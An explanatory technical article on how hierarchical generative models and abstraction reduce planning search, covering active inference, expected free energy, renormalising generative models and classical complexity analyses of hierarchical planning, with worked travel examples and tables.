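# Hierarchical generative models and planning depth: how abstraction shortens search and what it costs

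## Planning depth and generative models

A person travelling to a distant city first chooses the city, then a way to get to the airport, and decides where to put each foot only while walking. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) breaks such a journey down into its smallest movements. Calling a taxi requires finding a telephone and dialling each digit, and lifting the receiver takes muscle contractions of its own. People don't plan these contractions while choosing the city. A planner that did would have to compare entire journeys as sequences of tiny movements, and there are far too many of those to compare.

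If a planner has b options at each step (the branching factor) and looks d decision steps ahead in one search (the planning depth), there are b^d possible action sequences, because each option leads to b more at the next step. With four options per step, ten steps give about a million sequences (1,048,576) and twenty give about 1.1 trillion. In *The value of abstraction*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2019) call this growth the major problem for planners that simulate forward from the present. Faster hardware helps little, since with four options per step, a computer a thousand times faster can search only about five steps further in the same time.

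A hierarchical generative model is a stack of probabilistic models in which a single state at one level sets the starting point and course of a whole sequence at the level below. An agent with such a model can choose a few coarse steps first and fill in the detail afterwards. A flat planner instead searches over primitive actions (the smallest ones it has) at a single timescale.

### What the agent's model contains

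*A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) defines an agent as model-based if it learns or is given a model of the environment's transitions and rewards and uses that model to simulate experience for planning. A model-free agent relies only on real experience. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) write that model-free methods eventually perform well on continuous control tasks but need many interactions with the world. A model-based agent can learn more from each interaction, but planning with its model requires computation for search.

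A generative model is a probabilistic model of how hidden states change under actions and produce observations. *Deep temporal models and active inference* (Friston, Rosch and colleagues, 2017) defines it more generally as a specification of how consequences follow from causes. An agent can run the model forwards to predict what it will observe, or backwards to infer what caused an observation.

The model is usually a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has four parts that matter here. Take a traveller in an unfamiliar airport terminal. The hidden states are the possible situations, such as which corridor the traveller is in, which the traveller can only infer. The observations are what the traveller senses, such as a sign overhead, and a table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The transitions are a set of tables, B, one for each action,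 which give the probability of moving from one state to another. For example, walking left from security might lead to the shops nineteen times in twenty. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The preferences, C, specify which observations the agent wants, here the sight of the right gate with the flight still boarding. Reinforcement learning uses a numerical reward instead of preferences, and Nuijten and de Vries convert rewards into preferences by making the preference for an observation proportional to the exponential of its reward.

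Rangarajan and Rao (2026), in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, write the model as one product. For a given action sequence it reads

p(observations, states) = p(s₁) × ∏ p(oₜ | sₜ) × ∏ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

that is, the probability of the starting state, times the probability of each observation in its state, times the probability of each step from one state to the next. If every observation reveals the state exactly, the problem shrinks to an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). Otherwise the agent carries a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and updates it as observations arrive.

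The word "policy" has two meanings in this literature. In reinforcement learning, it is a rule that maps states to actions, while in most active inference work, including Rangarajan and Rao's, it is a fixed sequence of actions. Nuijten and de Vries avoid the ambiguity by calling the fixed sequence a plan and keeping "policy" for a rule that chooses each action based on what came before. There can be many more rules than plans. Four actions and three steps allow 4³ = 64 plans. If either of two observations can follow each action, a rule has to fix one choice at the first step, two at the second and four at the third, so there are seven choices and 4⁷ = 16,384 possible rules.

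The horizon is the number of future time steps that a plan covers. For a flat planner, it equals the planning depth. With macro-actions, which are high-level choices that each stand for several primitive actions, the horizon can exceed the planning depth. For example, a search three decisions deep can cover a horizon of thirty steps.

### Active inference and expected free energy

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that came out of neuroscience, much of it from Karl Friston's group at University College London. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes a creature with an internal model that predicts its sensations. The creature revises its beliefs until the model fits what it has sensed, and it picks actions that should bring about the sensations it prefers. The model assigns high probability to preferred sensations, so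 an agent that prefers to be warm expects to be warm and acts to become warm. Da Costa and colleagues derive this from statistical physics and add a hypothesis about how brains carry it out, but an engineer can use the planning method without accepting the derivation or the hypothesis.

What the method needs is a score for future courses of action, and that score is the expected free energy, G. For one future time step under a plan π,

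G = KL[ q(o | π) ‖ p(o) ] + E[ H( p(o | s) ) ].

The first term, risk, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observations the agent predicts, q(o | π), and the ones it prefers, p(o). It is zero when the two distributions match. The second term, ambiguity, is the average entropy (spread) of the observations that the predicted states would produce. The agent sums both terms over every step to the horizon, and a lower total is better.

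Suppose a traveller can take a train or a bus to the airport, with a 90% chance of catching the flight by train and a 50% chance by bus. The flight leaves from one of two equally likely gates, and the traveller has no preference between them. A display on the bus shows the right gate. The one on the train is broken and shows either gate at random, so taking the train has an ambiguity of ln 2 = 0.69. The risk depends on how strongly the traveller prefers to catch the flight.

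| Preferred chance of catching the flight | Option | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | train | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | bus | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | train | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | bus | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.83 |

With the milder preference, the traveller takes the bus for its working display. A slightly sharper preference reverses the choice. Nuijten and de Vries make the same point about their own agent: the formula has no explicit weight on exploration, but the scale of the preferences acts as one. The zero risk in the first row is also odd. Risk is smallest when the predicted distribution matches the preferred one, so a train certain to get the traveller to the flight on time would have a risk of 0.11, slightly worse than a train that fails one time in ten. A designer who wants certainty has to specify preferences that are close to certain.

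The same score can be rearranged as the expected cost of the observations minus the information they should give about the hidden state. An agent that minimises it will therefore switch on a light in a dark room before doing anything else, which Da Costa and colleagues give as an example of a move that lowers ambiguity. In Rangarajan and Rao's grid of five rooms, one room returns noisy observations, and active inference prefers a longer route around it. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) notes that the ambiguity term disappears when the state is fully observable. For agents that are still learning their model, the score often includes a further term, novelty. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* describes this term as favouring observations that make the agent more certain of the model's parameters.

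There is evidence that the information terms help an agent reach its goals. Nuijten and de Vries trained an agent from scratch on four control problems with sparse rewards. In its tenth episode, it kept a pendulum upright in 75% of the steps and a pole balanced on a cart in 89%, more than any of the reinforcement learning methods they compared it with. Without the information terms, the agent failed to reach the goal in its tenth episode on three of the four problems, although a random policy reached it. The tasks are small, however, and the agent plans without a hierarchy.

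In the standard scheme, the agent computes the expected free energy G of every plan and turns the scores into probabilities. The number of plans grows exponentially with the horizon, since b actions and T steps give b^T plans. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) gives this exhaustive evaluation as the reason most active inference agents of the time could not solve large problems.

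When a plan's score is a sum of rewards that depend only on states and actions, a planner can work out the value of each state once and reuse it for every path that passes through that state. This is dynamic programming, and its computation grows with the number of states instead of the number of action sequences, though the number of states is often enormous as well. Expected free energy also includes information gain, which depends on what the agent believes. Two routes to the same state can leave the agent with different beliefs, so Nuijten and de Vries conclude that dynamic programming over states does not apply. An agent can still use expected free energy without the full exponential computation needed to score every sequence. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) lists tree searches over future beliefs and a scheme that computes the score recursively,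 and Nuijten and de Vries improve a plan by gradient descent without enumerating the alternatives.

Da Costa and colleagues considered reducing computation by no longer evaluating a plan once its score falls far behind the best one. They judged that this could not cope with long horizons. As one explanation of how animals do so, they proposed a hierarchy in which plans with limited horizons are nested inside slower ones.

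### Receding-horizon control

A standard way to handle long horizons in control engineering is to plan a short way ahead and replan often, which is called receding-horizon control or model predictive control. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the loop: estimate the current state, solve a planning problem over a fixed number of steps, apply only the first control, take new measurements, shift the horizon forward by one step and repeat. The agent discards most of every plan, but each new observation corrects the errors that have built up in the model's predictions.

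Some controllers execute several actions from each plan before replanning. *AdaReP* (2026) compares replanning at every step with executing the first m actions of each plan. In a 100-step task, m = 5 cuts the number of searches from 100 to 20, but four of every five actions then depend on unchecked predictions. *LePlanner* (2026), a planner for learned world models, executes one block of actions at a time in its main configuration.

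A flat planner with four options at each step faces about 1.1 trillion sequences if it searches a twenty-step task to the end. If it looks five steps ahead and replans at every step, it evaluates only 20 × 4⁵ = 20,480. But when the only reward is eight steps away, a five-step search predicts the same reward for every plan, so the planner has no grounds for choosing. Designers therefore often add a terminal cost, an estimate of how good or bad the last predicted state is, and the planner's performance then depends on that estimate. In a hierarchy, a higher level can supply the missing guidance by giving the level below a subgoal, or intermediate target.

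### State abstraction and temporal abstraction

Planning at a higher level means dropping detail, and people often confuse two ways of doing this. State abstraction merges detailed states into a macro-state, while temporal abstraction merges steps into a macro-action. Ho and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hiker who has to get back to a camp on the far side of a river. The hiker uses state abstraction to treat the many positions west of the river as one state, and temporal abstraction to treat the many sequences of footsteps that cross the bridge as one choice.

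State abstraction and temporal abstraction can each occur alone. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, points out that a robot's choice of route often does not depend on what the robot is carrying. A robot that ignores its load has fewer states to distinguish, but it still moves one step at a time, so its planning depth stays the same. The options of Sutton and colleagues let an agent make one choice that covers many time steps while keeping its full description of the state. An option consists of a policy, a stopping condition and a set of states in which it can start. In their example, opening a door, the policy is for reaching, grasping and turning the knob. The option stops when the door is open and is available only where there is a door.

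Temporal abstraction reduces the exponent in b^d, while state abstraction mainly reduces the number of states the agent has to evaluate. State abstraction can also shrink the search tree when actions have random outcomes. The tree then branches on chance as well as on actions, and Ho and colleagues note that merging states with the same best action reduces the number of these chance branches.

Dietterich's experiments suggest that state abstraction matters more than discussions of subtasks usually imply. His hierarchical learner was much faster than a flat one when its subtasks could ignore irrelevant parts of the state. When they could not, it did no better than an earlier hierarchical method and sometimes did worse. These experiments tested learning, and the relative importance of state abstraction and subtasks may differ for planning.

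Many hierarchical systems use both kinds. Rangarajan and Rao group the cells of a nine-by-nine grid into five macro-states, one per room, and learn macro-actions that lead from room to room. Friston and colleagues compare the timing in their layered models to a clock, whose second hand completes a full cycle for each tick of the minute hand. Robots have a similar arrangement for practical reasons. In an example drone from *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a trajectory planner runs about ten times a second and the flight controller beneath it runs about two hundred times a second.

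### A short history

Earl Sacerdoti's ABSTRIPS (1974) planned first with only the most critical preconditions of each action, then added the rest level by level. In 1999 Sutton and colleagues introduced options, a general form of temporal abstraction for reinforcement learning that a planner can use interchangeably with primitive actions. Dietterich's MAXQ, from the same period, split one decision problem into a hierarchy of smaller ones. In 2017 Friston and colleagues brought deep temporal models into active inference and demonstrated them with a simulation of reading. *From pixels to planning* (2024) extended this work to renormalising generative models, which group states and the paths between them at successively slower timescales.

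## How a layered model divides a decision

In a reading simulation that Friston and colleagues published in 2017, a simulated reader uses a two-level model to judge whether a four-word sentence is happy or sad. The language has three words, "flee", "feed" and "wait", and each word is a square with pictures in some of its quarters. A bird beside a cat means "flee", a bird beside seeds means "feed", and a bird diagonally opposite seeds means "wait". The upper level tracks which of six possible sentences this is and which word the reader has reached. The lower level tracks the current word and the quarter the eye is looking at.

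The reader starts by considering all six sentences equally likely. Each begins with "flee" or "wait", so the upper level has narrowed the first word to those two before the eye moves. The eye then finds a cat in the first quarter, so the word must be "flee", the only one of the two that contains a cat. The lower level passes this conclusion up as evidence, and the upper level rules out the sentences that begin with "wait" and predicts the second word from those that remain. The reader makes one or two eye movements per word and correctly judges the sentence happy. It also becomes sure that there is a bird in a quarter where it never looked, because "flee" requires one.

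The model splits the reader's choices between two levels. The upper level covers whether to move to the next word or stop and give a verdict, and the lower level covers where in the word to look next. The model's only preference is at the upper level, against giving a wrong verdict. Eye movements therefore serve only to reduce uncertainty about the word, and they stop once hardly any is left.

Other models of this kind pass more down to the lower level. *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* gives a general formula in which the higher state also sets the lower level's preferences, which amounts to giving it a subgoal. *Meta-control of the exploration-exploitation dilemma emerges from probabilistic inference over a hierarchy* describes a higher state that can constrain the lower level's expectations about its states, transitions or policies.

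### From one state above to a sequence below

The renormalising generative models in *From pixels to planning* link the levels by a path as well as a starting state. A path is a rule for how a state changes, such as "keep left" or "keep right" for someone walking through a building. The agent controls some paths and can only infer others, such as the direction of a ball's flight.

The traveller in the airport terminal now has a two-level model, whose upper state is "going to the gates". Given this upper state, a table, D, gives the probabilities of the starting states at the lower level, the most likely being the exit from security. A second table, E, does the same for the lower level's path, the most likely being "keep left". The path selects one of the transition tables in B. Under "keep left", the traveller moves from the exit to the shops, then to the long corridor, then to the gates.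 At each of these four places, A gives the probabilities of the signs the traveller might see. After the four lower steps, the upper level moves to its next state, "boarding", and D and E start a new lower-level sequence.

For a chosen series of upper-level paths U, the whole model is the product

p(states, lower paths, observations) = p(S₁) × ∏ p(Sₖ | Sₖ₋₁, Uₖ₋₁) × ∏ₖ { p(s₁ | Sₖ) × p(u | Sₖ) × ∏ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, u) × ∏ p(oₜ | sₜ) }.

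Capital letters stand for the upper level and small letters for the lower one. The braces hold one lower-level sequence, and each upper state Sₖ has its own. The four factors inside the braces come from D, E, B and A, in that order.

The layered model allows only some of the dependencies between variables that a fully general model would. Each observation depends only on the lower state at that moment. After the first step, each lower state depends only on the previous lower state and the path, so the upper state has no further direct influence.

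The most consequential omission is a link between the end of one sequence and the start of the next. The first state of a new sequence depends on the upper state, not on where the last sequence ended. If the traveller finishes one sequence at the gates, the lower level doesn't prevent the next from starting in the car park. Only the upper level can rule that out, by learning which upper states follow which. The lower states alone are therefore not Markov, because what comes after the gates also depends on the upper state.

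### Why each group has one parent

An image or a robot's sensor readings contain many variables, so a level usually consists of many small groups, each with its own state and path. In a renormalising model, several groups can share a parent at the level above, but no group has more than one parent, which keeps the linking tables small. If every variable has ten possible states, a lower variable with one parent needs a D table of 10 × 10 = 100 entries. If four parents determined it jointly, the table would need an entry for each of the variable's states under every combination of the parents' states, or 10 × 10⁴ = 100,000 entries. The same holds for E.

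The groups still influence each other. Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference*, describe the arrangement as moving the dependence between groups to higher levels. Two neighbouring patches of an image have no direct connection, but they agree because a shared parent or grandparent predicts both.

The restriction limits what a model can represent, since each state can only predict its own patch, independently of the others. The 2025 published version of *From pixels to planning* gives the example of one object partly hiding another. The model can generate such a picture by learning the patterns along the edge where the objects meet, without inferring how many objects there are. But such a model can't predict how the scene would look with the hidden object in front.

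### How beliefs pass between levels

The upper level passes its predictions down as priors, and the lower level multiplies them by any priors of its own. Suppose E gives "keep left" a probability of 0.8, but the lower level's own prior gives it 0.3 because the left-hand corridor is often closed. Multiplying and normalising gives "keep left" a probability of 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63. The signs the traveller sees can then raise or lower this probability.

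The lower level returns two summaries to the upper level: its beliefs about where the sequence started and which path it followed. The upper level treats these as observations that are more likely under some upper states than others, just as the lower level treats signs.

In the reading simulation, the upper level updates only after the lower sequence has ended. Friston and colleagues note that both levels could update together, but they made the upper level wait so that a single routine could solve each level separately. The renormalising models follow the same schedule. The top level sends its predictions down, and the level below runs its short sequence and returns its result. At each step of that sequence, it has to wait for the level beneath it.

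### Planning one step at a time

In the 2017 scheme, a policy is generally a sequence of actions, so the number of policies at any one level can still grow exponentially with their length. The reading simulation avoids this because its policies differ only in the next action. *From pixels to planning* instead defines a policy as a combination of paths, one for each part of the state that the agent controls. A traveller who can walk in four directions and use a phone in three ways has 4 × 3 = 12 policies, however far ahead they plan.

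Some exponential growth remains, because the number of policies multiplies with each added part the agent controls. A robot arm with ten joints and three paths per joint has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies for a single step.

In the reconstruction by Zaghw and colleagues, the agent predicts the next state and observations under each policy and computes the expected free energy of that one step. A step covers more time at higher levels. If a model has three levels, each higher step spans four steps of the level below, and the smallest step lasts a minute, then looking one step ahead covers one minute at the bottom level, four at the middle and sixteen at the top.

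| Level | One step lasts | Choices in 16 minutes | Example of a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 16 minutes | 1 | go to the gates |
| Middle | 4 minutes | 4 | clear security |
| Bottom | 1 minute | 16 | join the shorter queue |

At the top level, the traveller compares options by what each predicts for the next sixteen minutes, without working out individual minutes. Choosing "go to the gates" sets the start and path of a sequence of four middle-level states, such as clearing security and crossing the shopping area. Each of these does the same for four one-minute states at the level below. If the traveller has a choice to make at every level, the sixteen minutes involve 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 choices, each with a planning depth of one.

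The turn-taking delays updates at the higher levels. If the traveller finds a corridor closed in the second minute, beliefs at the bottom level change at once. On the schedule described above, the closure affects the middle level only after the fourth minute and the top level only after the sixteenth.

### Building the hierarchy from data

Friston and colleagues wrote the tables of the reading model by hand. That is impractical for a video, so *From pixels to planning* introduces fast structure learning, a procedure that builds the hierarchy from recorded data, starting at the lowest level. The word "renormalising" comes from physics, where it means replacing a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that keeps the properties of interest.

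The procedure first groups the variables. For images, it groups neighbouring blocks of pixels. The reference code also has a more general method, which Zaghw and colleagues describe. It measures how much information each pair of variables shares over time and groups the variables that share most. Finding the best groups exactly would require trying every combination, so the code approximates them using the principal eigenvector of the matrix of shared information. This eigenvector gives each variable a membership score, and the code keeps the highest-scoring variables, up to a maximum group size. It then repeats the process with the remaining variables.

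Next, each distinct pattern within a group becomes a state. In Zaghw and colleagues' example, two binary variables pass through (0,0), (0,1), (0,1) and (1,1). There are three distinct patterns, so the sequence of states is 1, 2, 2, 3. Each state is only a label for a pattern that occurred in the data.

The procedure then records which states follow which. State 1 always leads to state 2, but state 2 leads once to itself and once to state 3. One transition table can't hold both successors of state 2 as definite rules, so the code creates two paths. Under path 1, state 1 leads to state 2 and state 2 stays at state 2. Under path 2, state 2 leads to state 3.

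Finally, the procedure shortens the sequence. If each higher step covers two lower ones, the four states become two events. The first event starts in state 1 and follows path 1, which produces 1, 2. The second starts in state 2 and follows path 2, which produces 2, 3. Together they reproduce the original sequence exactly. These two events are the data for the next level, where the procedure again groups variables, labels patterns and records transitions. It stops when a single group covers everything.

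The model does not have to learn D and E separately. The starting states and paths of the lower sequences are observations for the upper level, so the upper level's ordinary A table gives their probabilities under each event. The lower level uses these probabilities as its D and E.

A level built this way never has more states than there were distinct patterns in the training data. This keeps the tables small when the training set is small, but it also leaves the model without a state for any pattern missing from the data. Zaghw and colleagues point out that later inference doesn't add one automatically.

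### Pictures, music and simple games

*From pixels to planning* applies this procedure to several kinds of data. For handwritten digits, the model's structure came from thirteen images of each digit. The model then processed 10,000 more images, once each, and updated its tables only when an image would make them more informative, which happened for about a fifth of the images. The trained model classified 95.1% of unseen digits correctly. Accuracy was 99.8% among the half that fitted the model best, so the fit gives some indication of which answers are less reliable.

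The procedure handled sequences in the same way. It compressed each wingbeat cycle in a short video of a dove into eight events. When the model received only one quarter of the picture, it filled in the other three by the sixth frame. The procedure compressed a recording of jazz piano into sixteen one-bar events, and the model could continue playing in eight-bar stretches.

Only the games involve planning. In a simple version of Pong, a paddle has to return a ball that bounces around a box at constant speed. The researchers generated 21,280 frames with random paddle movements and kept 1,024 of them, in stretches that ran from one hit to the next without a miss. Structure learning took about 18 seconds on a personal computer and produced three levels. The top level had 233 events of four time steps each, and any event could lead to at most three others.

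Reward was used only to select the frames for training. Because the model was trained only on successful play, it can predict only successful play, and the agent acts to make those predictions come true. The lower levels turn the predicted event into predicted frames, and the agent moves the paddle to its position in the next predicted frame. The agent controls transitions only at the top level, so the game doesn't test the arrangement with separate choices at every level.

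Looking one event ahead was not enough either, because there is often no hit within that range. The published version reports that a hit can be up to six events, or 24 time steps, away, where the preprint gave sixteen events. The agent therefore works backwards, using a method the researchers call inductive inference. It marks the events that contain a hit, then the events that can lead to one of those in one transition, then in two, and so on. It then avoids events that would put a hit out of reach. The computation grows with the number of events and the links between them rather than with the number of possible sequences. This resembles dynamic programming, which ordinarily can't be used with expected free energy. It works here because the goal events are fixed and the agent is nearly certain which events can follow which.

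In the reported run, the Pong agent never missed the ball. A simplified version of Breakout was harder. The ball started from random positions, and the paddle sometimes failed to make the predicted movement. The researchers doubled the number of training frames to 2,048. The Breakout agent missed occasionally, then waited for an event it recognised and resumed play.

*From pixels to planning* contains no benchmarks, on the grounds that active inference aims to maximise the evidence for a model, not to score well on a task. Yet it calls it "self-evident" that the methods generally need less data than existing machine learning. The Pong figures don't establish this. The agent learned from 1,024 frames, but finding them took more than twenty times as many frames of random play, and the paper doesn't compare the agent with any other method on the same game.

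The compression was also slight. Of the 256 four-step events in the 1,024 frames, 233 were distinct, so the top level is close to a recording of the training data with a few added junctions. That may be enough for Pong, because the ball is so predictable. The preprint concludes that such models are "necessarily brittle", because they don't recognise or respond to events that are new to them. It compares them to someone who has learned to ride a bicycle from a standing start and, after a fall, can only go back to the start.

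### Where the equations and the code differ

For two years, anyone who wanted to use these models had to work from compact equations and from code embedded in SPM, a large MATLAB package for brain imaging. In 2026 Zaghw and colleagues, including Friston and Da Costa, derived the equations step by step and translated the code into Python. They found that the code follows a somewhat different procedure from the equations.

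To handle uncertainty, the equations average the logarithms of probabilities, while the code averages the probabilities first and then takes the logarithm. The results can differ considerably. Suppose a traveller has no idea which of two terminals they are in. In terminal 1 a walk starts beside the shops 99% of the time, and in terminal 2 only 1% of the time. From the signs alone, the lower level assigns a 70% probability to the walk having started beside the shops. Averaging probabilities gives terminal 1 a probability of 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.70, which is also the exact Bayesian answer in this case. Averaging logarithms gives 0.86 after a single update, which is much more confidence than the signs justify. Zaghw and colleagues note that the two methods give similar results when the agent's beliefs are sharp and its tables are based on plenty of data.

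The same difference affects tables that the agent has barely learned. The models store probabilities as counts. With one count for each of two outcomes, the code uses the average probability, which is 0.5. The equations use the average logarithm, which corresponds to a probability of 0.37, so they give both outcomes a lower probability than the code does. With a hundred counts for each outcome, the gap almost disappears.

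The equations also differ from the code in that they base a belief about one moment on what came both before and after it. The code predicts forward from the past and corrects the prediction with only the current observation. Under the equations, a sign that the traveller sees in the fourth minute can therefore reveal where the walk began, but the code allows this only if the agent runs an optional replay of the sequence afterwards.

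The other two differences concern how the hierarchy is built. In the published theory, an agent compares alternative structures and adds a state only when the larger model scores better. The fast procedure adds a state whenever a pattern is sufficiently unlike the ones it already has, without comparing models. It also passes each state upward as a certainty. Even if a pattern fits one state only slightly better than another, the next level receives the better fit with a probability of one. The equations allow uncertain summaries throughout, and Zaghw and colleagues list their use in structure learning as a next step.

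To check the translation, Zaghw and colleagues ran the MATLAB and Python versions on the same inputs and compared intermediate and final results, mostly to within one part in ten million. The demonstrations included a simulated drone that looks around a scene with a moving object, and a Pong-like game that the model learns from pixels. All the tests passed. In the game, 51 of the 58 groups of variables matched when Python did its own grouping, and the agent behaved as before. The comparison shows that the Python code does what the MATLAB code does, even where the MATLAB code departs from the equations. Zaghw and colleagues state that it doesn't validate the framework itself, and they leave benchmarks against other methods to future work.

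## How much search the division saves

A flat planner that looks d steps ahead with b options per step compares b^d sequences. Now suppose a two-level planner has B macro-actions, each standing for k primitive steps. The upper level covers the same distance in d/k choices, so it compares B^(d/k) sequences. The best of them divides the route into d/k segments, and the lower level searches each segment separately at a cost of b^k. The total is

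B^(d/k) + (d/k) × b^k.

A 24-step plan can be divided into four macro-actions of six steps each. With four options at each level, the upper level compares 4⁴ = 256 sequences and the lower level compares 4 × 4⁶ = 16,384, for a total of 16,640. A flat planner compares 4²⁴, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, roughly 17 billion times as many.

A flat planner pairs every way of taking the first six steps with every way of taking the next six, and so on to the end, so the number of options multiplies with each segment. Once the upper level of a hierarchical planner has fixed the subgoals, the lower level can plan each segment independently, so the options only add up. It therefore never considers a slow first segment that would have made the second one quick.

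The length of the macro-actions matters a great deal. For the same 24 steps and four options, the counts are:

| Steps per macro-action | Upper-level sequences | Lower-level sequences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16,777,216 | 192 | 16,777,408 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 512 | 66,048 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 1,536 | 5,632 |
| 6 | 256 | 16,384 | 16,640 |
| 8 | 64 | 196,608 | 196,672 |
| 12 | 16 | 33,554,432 | 33,554,448 |

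Short macro-actions leave too many choices at the upper level, and long ones require a deep search at the lower level. The best length is close to the square root of d, which is 4.9 here. Even the worst row requires about eight million times less searching than flat search.

These counts hold only if the upper level can predict the result of a macro-action in one step. If it has to simulate all six primitive steps each time, its work grows sixfold but is still small in this example.

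With two levels and a fixed k, search still grows exponentially with d, as B^(d/k), but more slowly. Planners that learn estimates of long-term value have a similar problem with errors. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a hierarchy cuts the effective horizon only from T to T/k, so noise in the high-level estimates still builds up over long tasks. Longer segments don't remove the exponential growth either, because b^k grows with k. *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion* (2025) describes an earlier planner that searches over multi-step subplans and whose computation grows exponentially with their expected length. That planner took 8 to 10 times as long as a method without search in medium mazes, and 30 to 40 times as long in giant ones.

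### Adding levels

Adding levels keeps each search short. With three levels of four steps each, the top level makes four choices, the middle level divides each of them into four, and the bottom level divides each of those 16 into four, giving 64 primitive steps. This takes 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 searches of 4⁴ = 256 sequences each, or 5,376 sequences in all. A flat planner would have to search 4⁶⁴ sequences, about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

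In general, the planner runs (d − 1)/(k − 1) searches, each of size b^k. A fourth level extends the route to 256 steps and raises the total search to 85 × 256 = 21,760, so a route four times as long takes about four times as much search. The search needed for a fully detailed plan grows linearly with d.

An agent can start moving long before the plan is fully detailed. It needs one search at the top level, one at the middle level for the first subgoal, and one at the bottom level for the first part of that subgoal, for a total of 3 × 256 = 768 sequences. A fourth level adds 256 more, so the number of sequences searched to find the next action grows with the logarithm of d.

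The agent still has to run the remaining searches as it goes. If each level replans only when it reaches the end of its segment, the whole journey takes the same 5,376 evaluations as before, but the agent avoids working out details that later observations might overturn. If all three levels replan after every primitive step, the journey can take up to 64 × 768 = 49,152 evaluations, about nine times as many. The renormalising models described earlier search less than either. Each of the 21 choices in the sixteen-minute walk through the airport has a planning depth of one, so with four options per choice the traveller makes only 84 evaluations, but no level compares sequences of its own choices.

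With parallel computing, the full plan also takes logarithmic time. In *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, Montgomery and Durfee (1993) pass each subproblem to a separate processor. In the 64-step example, sixteen processors could finish the bottom level in the time of one search and the whole plan in the time of three. The total work stays linear, and most of the processors are idle until the bottom level is searched.

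### What linear growth requires

Montgomery and Durfee credit Richard Korf (1987) and Craig Knoblock with showing that abstraction can reduce exponential search to linear. Knoblock derived the result in *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* (1990) but said its assumptions would be difficult to guarantee in general. He found that a single abstract level reduces search from b^n to √n × b^√n, where n is the solution length. This matches the best row of the table, in which the segments are about as long as the upper-level plan.

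Knoblock's analysis needs five assumptions:

- the number of levels grows with the logarithm of the solution length;
- each level's plan is longer than the one above by the same factor, k;
- the subproblems are all the same size;
- the finished plan is at most a constant factor longer than the shortest one;
- the planner backtracks only within a subproblem, and never has to reopen a choice made at a higher level or in another segment.

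Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, point out that designers can add levels as the problem grows in some domains, but usually work with a fixed number. With a fixed number of levels, the segments have to get longer as the problem grows. A two-level planner with four options searches 9 × 4⁸ = 589,824 sequences for 64 steps and 17 × 4¹⁶, about 73 billion, for 256 steps. The planner that adds a level searches 21,760 for 256 steps.

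Uneven subgoals also reduce the savings. If the four segments of the 24-step route take 3, 3, 3 and 15 steps instead of six each, the lower-level count rises from 16,384 to more than a billion, nearly all of it in the last segment. In the extreme case Bacchus and Yang consider, one segment is as long as the entire plan and the hierarchy saves no search.

Segments can also depend on each other. A traveller who spends all their cash on the taxi may be unable to pay for the train at the other end. Bacchus and Yang note that if r segments interact, the planner has to search them together, over b^(rk) sequences. When two of the four six-step segments interact, that pair alone has 4¹² = 16.8 million sequences to search at the lower level. *Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) gives a small example for a planner that generates segments independently. Five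 segments with two workable versions of each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but only two form a coherent plan.

The Tower of Hanoi meets all five assumptions. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. The most abstract version has only the largest disk, which takes one move. Adding the other disks one by one, from largest to smallest, lengthens the plan to three moves, then seven, then fifteen, because each new disk moves only once before each move already in the plan and once after the last. Montgomery and Durfee timed a program on this puzzle and found that its running time grew exponentially with the length of the solution without the hierarchy, but linearly with it. The solution roughly doubles in length with each added disk, so the hierarchical planner still takes about twice as long each time.

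Knoblock (1991), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, also tested domains in which the assumptions do not strictly hold. Montgomery and Durfee tried a task in which delivery robots have to avoid collisions. Grouping the robots into teams still helped, although the task violated many of the assumptions. When the researchers relaxed the assumptions further, the hierarchy added computation without saving any.

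The saving also depends on how the flat planner searches. In *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi*, Knoblock (1990) found an exponential reduction against breadth-first search, which explores the whole space. The reduction was smaller against depth-first search, which follows one line of moves until it fails, and depended on how often that search had to back up. The figure of 17 billion compares the hierarchy with a planner that searches exhaustively, which few practical planners do.

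### When different routes lead to the same state

Many of the 2.8 × 10¹⁴ sequences in the 24-step example pass through the same places. If the agent moves around a grid of 450 cells and the outcome of each move is certain, dynamic programming can find an optimal plan by considering four moves from each cell at each step. This takes at most 24 × 450 × 4 = 43,200 one-step predictions. The two-level tree search makes 22,180 predictions, counting every step of every partial sequence, so its advantage is about a factor of two over dynamic programming, compared with a factor of billions over searching every sequence.

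Hengst, Pagnucco and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning and Planning in Cognitive Hierarchies*, calculate how much effort this division saves a robot learning its way around a grid of five rooms with 90 cells each. Reinforcement learning in such a grid takes effort proportional to the square of the number of states, so a flat learner's effort is 450² = 202,500. With one learner per room and a planner that chooses between rooms, the effort is 5 × 90² + 5² = 40,525, about a fifth as much. The rooms are alike except for their doorways, so the robot can learn a single room and reuse the result, which reduces the effort to about 90² + 5² = 8,125, or about 1/25 of the flat learner's.

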